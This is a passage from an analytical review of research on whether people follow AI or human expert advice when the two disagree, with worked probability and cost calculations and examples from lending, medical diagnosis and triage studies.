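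To estimate how much this preference reduces accuracy, suppose the two advisers make their mistakes independently, and approval and denial are equally likely to be right. When a 90% accurate adviser and a 70% accurate adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the better one is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that only the worse one is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Someone who always followed the better adviser would therefore be right in 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of disagreements. (If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is higher.) Lyvers's participants would have been right about 72% of the time when the expert was better and 64% when the algorithm was.

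When the advisers are equally accurate, siding with the human does not reduce accuracy, since each is right in half of the disagreements. A preference for experts does harm only when it leads people to side with an expert who is less accurate than the AI.

The loan decision had no correct answer, so none of these choices can be called over-reliance based on its outcome. Judged by what participants could have known beforehand, the 27% who followed the expert when the expert was less accurate come closest to under-relying on the algorithm. Only 13% followed the algorithm when it was less accurate.

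### When the manager already wants to approve or deny

People who consult two advisers often already have an opinion. In the third experiment, Lyvers told 800 participants that they were inclined either to approve or to deny the loan, then showed them the same conflict and accuracy figures.

The preference for the human shrank. When the expert and the algorithm were equally accurate, 212 of 396 participants (54%) followed the expert, which is compatible with no preference. When the expert was more accurate, 75% followed the expert, and when the algorithm was more accurate, 71% followed it. Overall, 515 of the 800 (64%) chose what they had already been inclined to do.

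The detailed counts show what happened when the more accurate adviser contradicted that inclination.

| More accurate adviser | Followed when it agreed with the manager's inclination | Followed when it contradicted the inclination |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 73 of 88 (83%) | 71 of 115 (62%) |
| Expert | 92 of 111 (83%) | 59 of 90 (66%) |

Support for the more accurate adviser fell by about 20 points when the manager was inclined to disagree with it, though most participants still sided with that adviser. It made little difference whether the adviser was the human expert or the algorithm. Lyvers had expected agreement with the manager to help the expert more than the algorithm, but found no sign of this.

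These results deserve less weight than those of the second experiment. Lyvers assigned the inclinations instead of measuring them. Participants told that they favoured approval approved 79% of the time, but those told that they favoured denial denied only 50% of the time. Many in the second group were probably still acting on their own wish to grant the loan. A manager with a firm view based on years of lending might be much harder to persuade. The groups also ranged from 30 to 66 people, which is oddly unequal for random assignment.

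### What makes an adviser look accurate

Outside experiments, people rarely see comparable accuracy figures for the AI and the human expert. They have to guess which is more accurate from other signs, and these can make the less accurate one look better.

According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), a *JAMA Network Open* study of American adults found that the AI's accuracy mattered more to participants than any other attribute of a medical visit that researchers asked about. Participants preferred systems that performed at least as well as specialists. A clinician's presence also raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%.

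The type of task affects how people see the human more than how they see the AI. In 2021, Larkin and colleagues asked people to imagine having a cancerous tumour that might spread or stay harmless, and to choose between immediate surgery and waiting a year. In a financial scenario, participants imagined owning shares mostly in oil and gas companies and decided whether to move towards renewable energy now or wait. They gave an initial judgement, then received advice from either an AI or a human expert. According to the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, participants revised their judgements more towards the human's advice in both cases, whether the advice was to act or to wait.

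Larkin and colleagues found that the human expert's advantage over the AI was larger in medicine than in finance, but participants responded to the AI about equally in both. Participants also reported more trust in medical professionals than in financial ones. These results suggest that doctors have the larger advantage because people think more highly of them than of financial advisers, not because people think less of medical AI.

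For moral questions, the human's advantage seems to come mostly from people knowing that a human expert gave the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants rated how useful they found advice on ethical dilemmas, and the AI's and the human expert's advice both averaged around 5 on a 7-point scale. Participants rated the human expert's advice 0.28 points higher than the AI's when they could see who had given it. When they couldn't, they rated the AI's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

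A recommendation that matches common sense also looks more accurate. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice. Each participant read that the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, but the wording was the same for all three. In one scenario, someone trying to lower their cholesterol asked about eating eggs. In another, someone with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room.

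Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice was intuitive. For the chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once. The counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Both kinds of advice were medically accurate.

| Advice | Average credibility, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| From the human nurse | 3.53 |
| From the AI nurse | 3.13 |
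| From ChatGPT | 3.21 |
| Intuitive, all sources | 3.46 |
| Counterintuitive, all sources | 3.12 |

These averages come from Dolan (2026), *People trust human nurses more than AI*. Advice lost about as much credibility by being counterintuitive (0.34 points) as by coming from ChatGPT instead of the nurse (0.32). The penalty for counterintuitive advice was larger in the chest-pain scenario, where rejecting good advice could matter more. Calling the system an AI nurse did not make its advice significantly more credible than ChatGPT's.

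Participants marked down correct advice because it sounded wrong, which counts against the idea that people track accuracy. A doctor who has to tell a patient something surprising would be marked down in the same way. If a chatbot gives the intuitive answer and the doctor doesn't, the patient may side with the chatbot even without any special regard for AI.

Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to identify the source of the advice, so their results cover only people who noticed the label. People who skim may care even less about who gave the advice. In an exploratory analysis, participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent. So people can prefer the human in general while some group has little or no such preference.

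Whether people prefer human or AI advice also depends on who the human is, which helps explain why Logg and colleagues found that people favoured an algorithm over a crowd of strangers. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki gave students news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model. The students estimated how much of each article a human had written, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT than from fellow students.

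In a later experiment, Fu and Hanaki added linguistic experts as advisers and repeated the ChatGPT condition. Students relied on the experts more than on their peers. They relied on the experts less than students had relied on ChatGPT in the original experiment, but more than students relied on it in the repetition. Reliance on ChatGPT had evidently fallen, and Fu and Hanaki suspect this was because students' beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed over time. If so, people's preference between advisers can reverse within a few years even when the task stays the same.

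Professionals do not always trust a human expert more than AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human. By contrast, the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' work gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. This difference may be because the forecasters saw only a number, whereas physicians can judge whether a clinical recommendation makes sense.

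People who can judge advice can still miss its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. Treating AI and human advice equally is a good sign only if the advice is equally good.

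Explaining how an algorithm works may not make it look more accurate. In another study in the same dissertation, Lyvers gave participants information about how a loan algorithm worked. This affected both what they knew and how complex the algorithm seemed, but only the apparent complexity explained the change in how well they felt they understood it. That feeling influenced how willing they were to use the algorithm.

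Disagreement with an AI can change how competent a human expert looks. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who then consulted an AI system for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a human doctor, so the size of the effect may differ with a real one. But the experiment suggests that when two advisers disagree, people don't simply compare fixed opinions of them.

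### Deciding whether to use advice, and then how much

Participants in the loan experiments had to pick a side. When the answer is a number or a probability, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed that people first decide whether to use the advice at all (the "activation" stage) and then decide how far to move towards it (the "integration" stage).

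An average weight of advice of 0.4 can mean that everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that half ignored it while the other half moved 80% of the way. If people ignore an AI because they don't expect its advice to be useful, showing them its track record may lead them to consider it. The same information may do little for people who already use the advice but move cautiously.

Fu and Hanaki applied this account to their students with a statistical model that estimates the two stages separately. The source of the advice and the students' prior beliefs about it affected both stages. Students were more likely to use advice that was further from their first estimate, but those who used it gave it less weight. For example, someone who estimated 50% might ignore advice of 55%, and might move only a small part of the way towards advice of 90%.

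A much larger data set offers a partial test. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. They earned more on average by reporting their true beliefs. Each participant completed 160 rounds, and the data set contains 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

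Participants hardly changed a strong belief when the AI confirmed it. On average, they did not adjust their estimate of the probability that a person was over 21 if it was already above about 62% and the AI said "over 21", or below about 31% and the AI said "under 21". They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Participants who were almost sure that a person was under 21 changed their estimates more after the AI said "over 21" than undecided participants did.

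The standard model of learning from evidence predicts that people who are nearly certain will change their beliefs least. If a recommendation doubles the odds that a person is over 21, a belief of 50% rises by 17 points to 67%, but one of 10% rises by 8 points and one of 1% by only 1 point. Kovach and colleagues found the reverse, both among participants who had received information about the AI's accuracy and those who had not.

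A rule that Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid proposed in 2025 fits the averages better. Under this rule, a person keeps their belief if it is already consistent with the recommendation. Otherwise, they move part of the way towards the nearest belief that is consistent. For example, if "more likely over 21" means at least 50% and the person moves 30% of the way, a belief of 70% stays at 70%, 40% becomes 43%, and 10% becomes 22%.

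This resembles the two-stage account, because people first decide whether to change anything and then by how much. The results may also be consistent with Fu and Hanaki's finding that people give advice less weight when the gap is large. If the person who started at 10% moved only 20% of the way towards the advice, they would reach 18%, a rise of 8 points, compared with 3 points for the person who started at 40%.

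This evidence only partly supports the two-stage account. In that account, activation concerns whether people use advice at all, but participants who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them weren't rejecting its advice. Under Kovach and colleagues' criteria, only 46.7% of participants individually showed a threshold beyond which they stopped updating. A moderate average change after a contradiction could also come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, and the two-stage account is meant to distinguish between these. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would react as strongly if a doctor contradicted them.

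### Combining a company's AI, a personal AI and an expert

When people can combine advice, an AI can weaken an expert's influence without anyone siding with the AI. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person who has a first estimate *m*, receives a recommendation *A* from an adviser, and may also consult a personal AI assistant, which recommends *P*:

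without the personal AI: final estimate = (*m* + *aA*) / (1 + *a*)

with the personal AI: final estimate = (*m* + *aA* + *bP*) / (1 + *a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are how precise the person thinks each source is, relative to their own first estimate. If both equal 1, the adviser's estimate gets half the weight when the adviser is the only source and a third when the person also consults the AI, even though the person thinks the adviser is equally precise in both cases. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 130 and an AI recommendation of 160, the final estimate is 115 without the AI and 130 with it.

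Liu and Sinchaisri tested how people combine sources in an online forecasting game in which 69 participants played a city manager. Each round followed the standard advice procedure, and participants saw numerical advice labelled as coming from the organisation's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In rounds with both AI sources, participants gave some weight to each recommendation and roughly a third of the weight to their own first forecast. In other rounds, they had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, and some didn't try or tried without success.

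The roughly one-third figure concerns two AI systems, so it doesn't show whether people prefer an AI to an expert. But it does show that people don't always side with one adviser when two disagree. Access matters as well as preference, because a person who would give a chatbot's advice a lot of weight may never open it.

An adviser who expects clients to consult a chatbot also has a reason to adjust the advice. In the example above, an adviser who wanted the client to end up at 130 would recommend 160 if there were no AI, to offset the client's low first estimate. If there is an even chance that the client will also hear 160 from the AI, the best recommendation in the model is about 151. The client then ends up at about 125 without the AI's advice or 137 with it, instead of 130. In the game, a simpler version of this adjustment reduced the average error of participants' final forecasts but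 didn't remove it. Some of the disagreement between experts and AI could therefore be strategic, which would make it harder to work out who is more accurate.

### Whether the results carry over to real decisions

The loans in Lyvers's experiments were imaginary, as were the cancer patients and the people with chest pain, so these scenarios don't show how real stakes would affect people's choices. Landrum told Dolan that someone facing a real health scare might respond differently. Real stakes could make people attend more to accuracy, as payment and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. They could also make people choose whichever adviser is easier to defend afterwards. For a bank manager, that might be a senior colleague rather than software, or the other way round.

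Lyvers's samples are also weak evidence about bank managers, who can assess an applicant themselves and may know from experience when the software tends to fail. Lyvers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid 60 to 80 cents for each response. What they knew about lending came mainly from the instructions. Such samples are acceptable for studying lay users, who also have little to go on when a chatbot contradicts a professional.

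Another objection is that people may say they prefer human experts but then follow the AI. This applies most strongly to credibility ratings and surveys about medical visits, and less to Fu and Hanaki's students, who actually revised their answers. The best behavioural evidence against a preference for experts comes from Greubel and colleagues' investors, who were no less likely to choose the worse fund when a chatbot recommended it than when a financial professional did. Klingbeil and colleagues' participants also relied more on an AI than on an expert.

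Lyvers's loan experiments withheld the advisers' reasons to isolate the effect of the source, whereas Greubel and colleagues' advisers could argue their case and Klingbeil and colleagues' participants also saw the AI's reasoning. A preference for the human may decide whose advice people follow when each adviser gives only a verdict, but matter little when one gives a fluent explanation, as chatbots nearly always do. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here varied both explanations and accuracy in a direct conflict between an AI and an expert.

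Finally, some of the evidence is about an earlier kind of AI. Larkin and colleagues published before ChatGPT existed and described AI to participants as an advanced computer system that analyses large amounts of data. Lyvers's algorithm was a credit-scoring tool that people could not talk to. Patient Care Online (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Many people can now judge AI by their own experience, including experience of answers that sounded right but were wrong.

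Newer results are mixed. In Landrum and colleagues' July 2025 survey, people still found the human nurse more credible, although ChatGPT was already familiar. The internal medicine faculty showed almost no difference between sources, and Fu and Hanaki's students relied on ChatGPT less in the later experiment than in the earlier one. If people do follow apparent accuracy, we should expect such shifts as they revise their opinion of AI, and we can't use the 73% who followed the better algorithm in Lyvers's experiment to estimate how many would follow a chatbot today.

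## The view that following AI over an expert is often the right choice

When Lyvers told participants that the algorithm was right 90% of the time and the expert 70%, about a quarter of them still followed the expert. People who complain about over-reliance on AI tend to leave this mistake out. A third view of disagreements between AI and experts is that this mistake matters as much as following AI when the expert is more reliable. AI advice isn't wrong just because an expert disagrees with it, and people who reject better advice can harm themselves and others.

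Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a hospital patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improves at first, then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. An AI that has scanned the patient's records suggests that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, may explain the symptoms. The AI turns out to be right, so a team that dismissed its suggestion would have pursued the wrong cause.

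This view applies where the AI is likely enough to be right, given how bad each kind of mistake would be, and where users get advice as good as the system can give. It doesn't require AI to be the better adviser in general.

### Judging a choice by its outcome or by what the person could have known

Suppose an AI is right in 79 of its 100 disagreements with an expert. Someone who always follows the AI will be wrong 21 times, compared with 79 times for someone who always follows the expert. The usual definition counts each of these 21 errors as over-reliance. But unless the person following the AI could tell in advance which 21 cases it would get wrong, following it was the best choice in all 100. A researcher who looked only at the 21 errors might still conclude that this person trusts the AI too much.

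Judging reliance by its outcome can also make a bad choice look good. A user who follows a chatbot with no idea how accurate it is, and happens to get the right answer, has not over-relied by this standard. The choice may still have been reckless given what the user could have known.

Both standards are useful. Outcomes show how much harm reliance does, and a patient who received the wrong drug is harmed even if the choice was sensible. But only what someone can know beforehand helps decide what they should do the next time two advisers disagree.

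### How likely the AI is to be right in a disagreement

The figure of 79% comes from the calculation used earlier for Lyvers's loan advisers, which works for any question with two possible answers. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right and *e* the probability that the expert is right, and suppose that they make their errors independently. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the AI is right is *a*(1 − *e*), and the chance that only the expert is right is *e*(1 − *a*). The AI's share of the disagreements is therefore:

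probability that the AI is right = *a*(1 − *e*) / [*a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)]

| AI's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 79% |
| 70% | 90% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 90% | 92% |

Small differences in accuracy matter more when both advisers are good. Raising the AI's accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts its errors by four fifths, and whenever the two advisers disagree, at least one of them has made an error.

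Advisers often share errors because they work from the same test results or learned from the same textbooks. Suppose again that the AI is 90% accurate and the expert 70%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 3% of the time. If both are wrong 6% of the time, the AI alone is right in 24% of cases and the expert alone in 4%, so the AI is right in 86% of disagreements. If the expert makes every error the AI makes, the AI is right in every disagreement. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate adviser, whether that is the AI or the expert. They also make agreement weaker evidence that the advice is right. When these two agree, they are wrong 4.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 12.5% of the time if the expert makes all of the AI's errors.

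The formula fails when a question has more than two possible answers. If a chatbot diagnoses lupus and a doctor diagnoses pneumonia, the patient may have neither, so the denominator needs a third term for cases in which both are wrong in different ways. The more accurate adviser is still more likely to be right than the other, but less likely than the formula suggests, so there is more reason to seek a further test or opinion.

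### When one mistake costs more than the other

Being more likely to be right is not always enough. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right in a disagreement, C1 the cost of wrongly following it and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Following the AI costs (1 − *q*) × C1 on average, and rejecting it costs *q* × C2. Following it is cheaper when:

*q* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, so the user should follow an AI that has a 79% chance of being right. If wrongly following the AI would also hurt a third party, raising C1 from 1 to 6 while C2 stays at 1, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, and the user should follow the expert. The average harm would be 1.24 from following the AI and only 0.79 from following the expert. Under the outcome standard, this user under-relies on the AI in 79% of disagreements, even though following the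 expert is the correct choice each time.

A user who ignored the third party would see the losses as equal and follow the AI. That user would trust the AI the right amount, since 79% would be an accurate estimate, but would leave out someone else's loss. Better information about the AI's accuracy would not fix that mistake.

When the question is yes-or-no and the AI and the expert make errors independently, the rule is easier to apply using odds. An adviser who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and one who is right 70% of the time has odds of about 2.3 to 1. The user should follow the AI if its odds divided by the expert's exceed C1/C2. If wrongly following the AI is six times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the AI must be more than 93% accurate to be followed over an expert who is right 70% of the time, and more than 98% accurate if the expert is right 90% of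 the time.

Possible harm to third parties can also be a reason to follow the AI. If a chatbot recommends taking a feverish child to hospital and the paediatrician recommends waiting, wrongly following the chatbot may mean an evening in a waiting room, while wrongly rejecting its advice could mean the child dies. If the second mistake is six times as bad as the first, the parent should follow the chatbot whenever its chance of being right is above a threshold of 1/7, or about 14%. The parent should then go to hospital even if the chatbot is 70% accurate and the paediatrician 90%, because the chatbot still has a 21% chance of being right. If instead the paediatrician recommended hospital and the chatbot recommended waiting, wrongly rejecting the paediatrician's advice would be the worse mistake, and the case for following it would be overwhelming. A full account would also include the harm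 to other patients who are delayed by needless visits.

The rule assumes that the user has to choose at once, but often they can pay for another test or ask a second doctor. If both errors are equally bad, the best choice in the 79% case still carries an expected loss of 0.21, so a check that settled who was right would be worth up to that much. Including the third party's loss raises this limit to 0.79. The more others stand to lose, the more a user should spend on finding out who is right.

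### How accurate AI systems and doctors are

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, that compared the diagnostic system MAI-DxO with physicians on simulated cases. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

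Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how the simulation works in an earlier version of the study:

1. The physician or AI reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. They ask questions or order tests, as many as they like, before committing to a diagnosis.
3. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only what each request would have uncovered. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, it makes up a plausible result.
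4. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, which roughly means that the patient would have received the right treatment.

This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the AI has to work out what to ask. MAI-DxO decides what to ask by having one language model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

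The table applies the disagreement calculation to these scores, including the third term for cases in which both are wrong. It assumes that the physicians (who had references for the very hard cases) and the AI err independently and never make the same wrong diagnosis.

| Cases | AI right | Physician right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 75.8% | 8.7% | 15.5% |
| More typical emergency | 67.9% | 15.1% | 17.0% |

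If wrongly following the AI did as much harm as wrongly following the physician, the AI would be the better choice for both the very hard cases and the emergency cases. If it did six times as much harm, the AI would still be the better choice for the very hard cases, where it is right almost nine times as often as the physician, but not for the emergency cases, where it is right only 4.5 times as often.

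These figures come from a simulation with generalists. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists. In a real hospital, they might refer such patients to specialists, and EconoTimes notes that the *Science* study didn't include specialist teams either. The journal's cases also contain no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Nobody treated a patient based on the diagnoses. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients talk to the system and physicians assess them independently.

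Not all the evidence comes from simulations. In the test that Michigan Public reported, researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same Boston hospital found that an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did.

AI's advantage in diagnosis may not extend to other medical decisions. The Conversation's review of the field, *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), concludes that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites comparisons in which physicians and nurses were more accurate overall than AI tools at triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), but much of that work tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. Chatbots also make mistakes on everyday questions. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University found that chatbots answered about 76% of health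 questions accurately, according to ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026).

A patient can reasonably give an AI's opinion more weight than a family doctor's when working out what puzzling symptoms mean, but less weight when deciding whether to have an operation.

### What users get out of a chatbot

A system's accuracy in a test helps users only if they get equally accurate advice from it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study at Oxford, suggested that they often don't. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used any source they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.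 People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action (56.3% against less than 44.2%), partly because the models were much less accurate at this.

*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, attributes such results to people not sharing all their symptoms with the AI and interpreting its advice poorly. The trial is now recruiting participants and will test whether a more structured interface helps.

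*SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a much larger randomised study, bears on the first of these problems. In it, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five AI agents. One was an ordinary chatbot that left the conversation to the user. The other four asked follow-up questions; two used a standard list taught in medical schools, and two asked their own. All four were significantly more accurate than the ordinary chatbot at listing the diagnosis that participants later received from a healthcare provider. Apparently, people will supply much of what they fail to mention if they are asked.

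The same study, *SymptomAI* (2026), compared the agents with clinicians who read the same conversations, and reports an odds ratio of 2.56 in the AI's favour. If a clinician's list of up to five diagnoses included the right one half the time, the AI's list would include it about 72% of the time. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

The comparison is also limited because the study counted a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the one participants said their own healthcare provider had given them. Whenever the AI disagreed with that provider, it was marked wrong. The study can therefore show that the AI is better than a clinician reading a transcript, but not that it is better than the doctor who saw the patient, who is the one a user would have to overrule.

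The study also doesn't show what participants did with the list. Someone can give a chatbot every relevant fact, get a correct answer and still misread it. Medical training seems to help people both provide the relevant facts and interpret the answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The cases and models differed from those in the Oxford study, so training alone may not explain the difference between students and lay people.

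Practising doctors can also benefit from AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The model made them more accurate overall, although they sometimes relied on it when it was wrong. On this view, the gain in accuracy justifies the new errors, provided they are not much more harmful than the ones the model prevented.

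The evidence is weaker for lay users. In the formula, *a* should be the accuracy of the advice they take away from the conversation, which can be far below the headline figure. A patient who reads that an AI beat doctors by 83% to 36% and then types two lines into a general chatbot is using a different adviser from the one in the study.

### Unknown accuracies, missing facts and unusual cases

Users seldom know *a* or *e*, and published scores for AI are based on other people's questions. This makes the rule harder to apply, but it is still useful. When the costs are equal, a user only needs to judge which adviser is more accurate on this type of question. A user who is unsure of the AI's accuracy can average the plausible values. If the AI is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate and the expert is 70% accurate, the AI's average is 75%, which gives it a 56% chance of being right when the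 two disagree. That slightly favours following the AI when the costs are equal, but a third party's loss that raised C1 from 1 to 1.3 would reverse the choice.

The expert may also know facts that the AI never received. A doctor has examined the patient and may have known them for years. Breda and Sunshine acknowledge that a chat can miss body language, visual signs and medical records. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* shows that missing facts can make AI triage less accurate. Researchers gave the two models the records of 160 outpatients with low back pain, first only the main complaint and then the answers to a detailed questionnaire. ChatGPT's triage accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.1% and DeepSeek's from 84.4% to 90.6%.

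Consider triage as a yes-or-no question that a clinician gets right 85% of the time. ChatGPT would be right in about 35% of its disagreements with the clinician if it had only the main complaint, and in about 70% if it had the questionnaire. A user should therefore side with the clinician in the first case and, if a mistake in either direction would be equally harmful, with the chatbot in the second.

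A user can often test this objection by asking the expert for their reasons, giving the AI any new facts and seeing whether its recommendation changes. But a more confident second answer is only weak evidence that the AI is right. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), researchers gave a language model called Qwen extra information about 105 incomplete clinical cases. The model then made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time when the information was targeted and 57.1% when it was random, a difference the researchers consider inconclusive. Its diagnoses were no more accurate with targeted information (64.8%) than with random information (66.7%).

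Average accuracy can mislead even when the user knows it exactly. Suppose that 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a serious illness, and that the AI is 90% accurate and the doctor 70%, both for patients with the illness and for those without it. Across all disagreements, the AI is right 79% of the time. But when the AI diagnoses the illness and the doctor doesn't, the AI is right only 17% of the time, because healthy patients are so common that most of its positive diagnoses are wrong. When the AI rules the illness out and the doctor diagnoses it, the AI is right 99% of the time. This difference wouldn't show up in a benchmark without healthy patients, like the journal cases used to test MAI-DxO. Even a 17% chance of illness may justify another test if the illness is dangerous enough.

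An expert's confidence can also help patients judge whether the average result applies to their case. Breda and Sunshine found that the AI's advantage over clinicians was largest when the clinicians were least confident in their diagnoses. A patient therefore has more reason to take a chatbot's contrary answer seriously when the doctor is unsure than when the doctor has seen the same rash a hundred times.

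## Does trust in an AI predict whether people follow it?

People who trust an AI more are more likely to follow it, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI and treat the answers as a guide to what they would do. The link between trust and reliance is strong when people report their attitudes and intentions in the same questionnaire, but much weaker when researchers observe what individuals decide.

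### Attitudes and intentions when an algorithm contradicts analysts

The strongest link between trusting an AI and following it comes from *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025). The researchers asked 804 adults to imagine using a website that showed two recommendations about a stock side by side. Half saw an algorithm called Invest-AI recommend buying and a group of human analysts recommend selling. The other half saw the reverse.

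Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I would like to follow the call based on algorithmic recommendation". Later in the same questionnaire, they rated statements about their attitudes, for example that it is a good idea to invest with the help of algorithmic recommendations. Attitude to algorithms correlated 0.69 with the intention to follow the algorithm, so it accounts for about half of the variation in intention (0.69² = 0.48).

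That figure is probably inflated. The two statements are so similar that it would be odd to agree strongly with one and reject the other. People who had just said they would follow the algorithm may also have adjusted their stated attitude to match, and some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire. Nobody bought or sold anything, so participants risked nothing by stating an intention.

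The intention to follow the algorithm also correlated at 0.37 with the intention to follow the analysts, even though nobody could do both, since one recommendation was to buy and the other to sell. The ratings must therefore partly reflect a general readiness to act on advice, or to agree with questionnaire statements. For example, participants who were more willing to take risks rated both intentions higher.

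In a conflict, what matters is how much more someone wants to follow one adviser than the other. Subtracting each participant's intention to follow the analysts from their intention to follow the algorithm gives a measure of this preference. Pal and colleagues don't report how it correlates with attitudes, but their other figures are enough to work it out. The two intentions have standard deviations of 1.58 and 1.61, and the difference between them has one of 1.79. For attitude to algorithms:

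correlation with preference = (0.69 × 1.58 − 0.46 × 1.61) / 1.79 ≈ 0.20

| Attitude | Intention to follow the algorithm | Intention to follow the analysts | Preference for the algorithm over the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To algorithms | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| To human experts | 0.14 | 0.51 | −0.34 |

The link drops from 0.69 to 0.20 because people who liked algorithms were also more eager to follow the analysts. Attitude to experts predicted the preference better than attitude to algorithms did, and the gap between a person's two attitudes predicted it best, with a correlation of about 0.41. A study that measures only trust in the AI therefore misses much of what determines whom people follow when the AI and experts disagree.

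Pal and colleagues also found that the people most intent on following the algorithm were those who thought well of both algorithms and experts, averaging 4.80 on the 7-point scale. People who disliked algorithms and thought well of experts averaged 2.88. Pal and colleagues suggest that people who think well of both are less troubled when the two disagree. But 4.80 is barely above the 4.71 average for everyone who favoured algorithms, and the interaction between the two attitudes was only borderline significant in some of their checks. People who tend to give high ratings to everything would produce the same pattern.

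### Trust and behaviour among dermatologists

The link is much weaker when researchers record what people do. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues had 223 dermatologists in Germany judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which of its answers were wrong.

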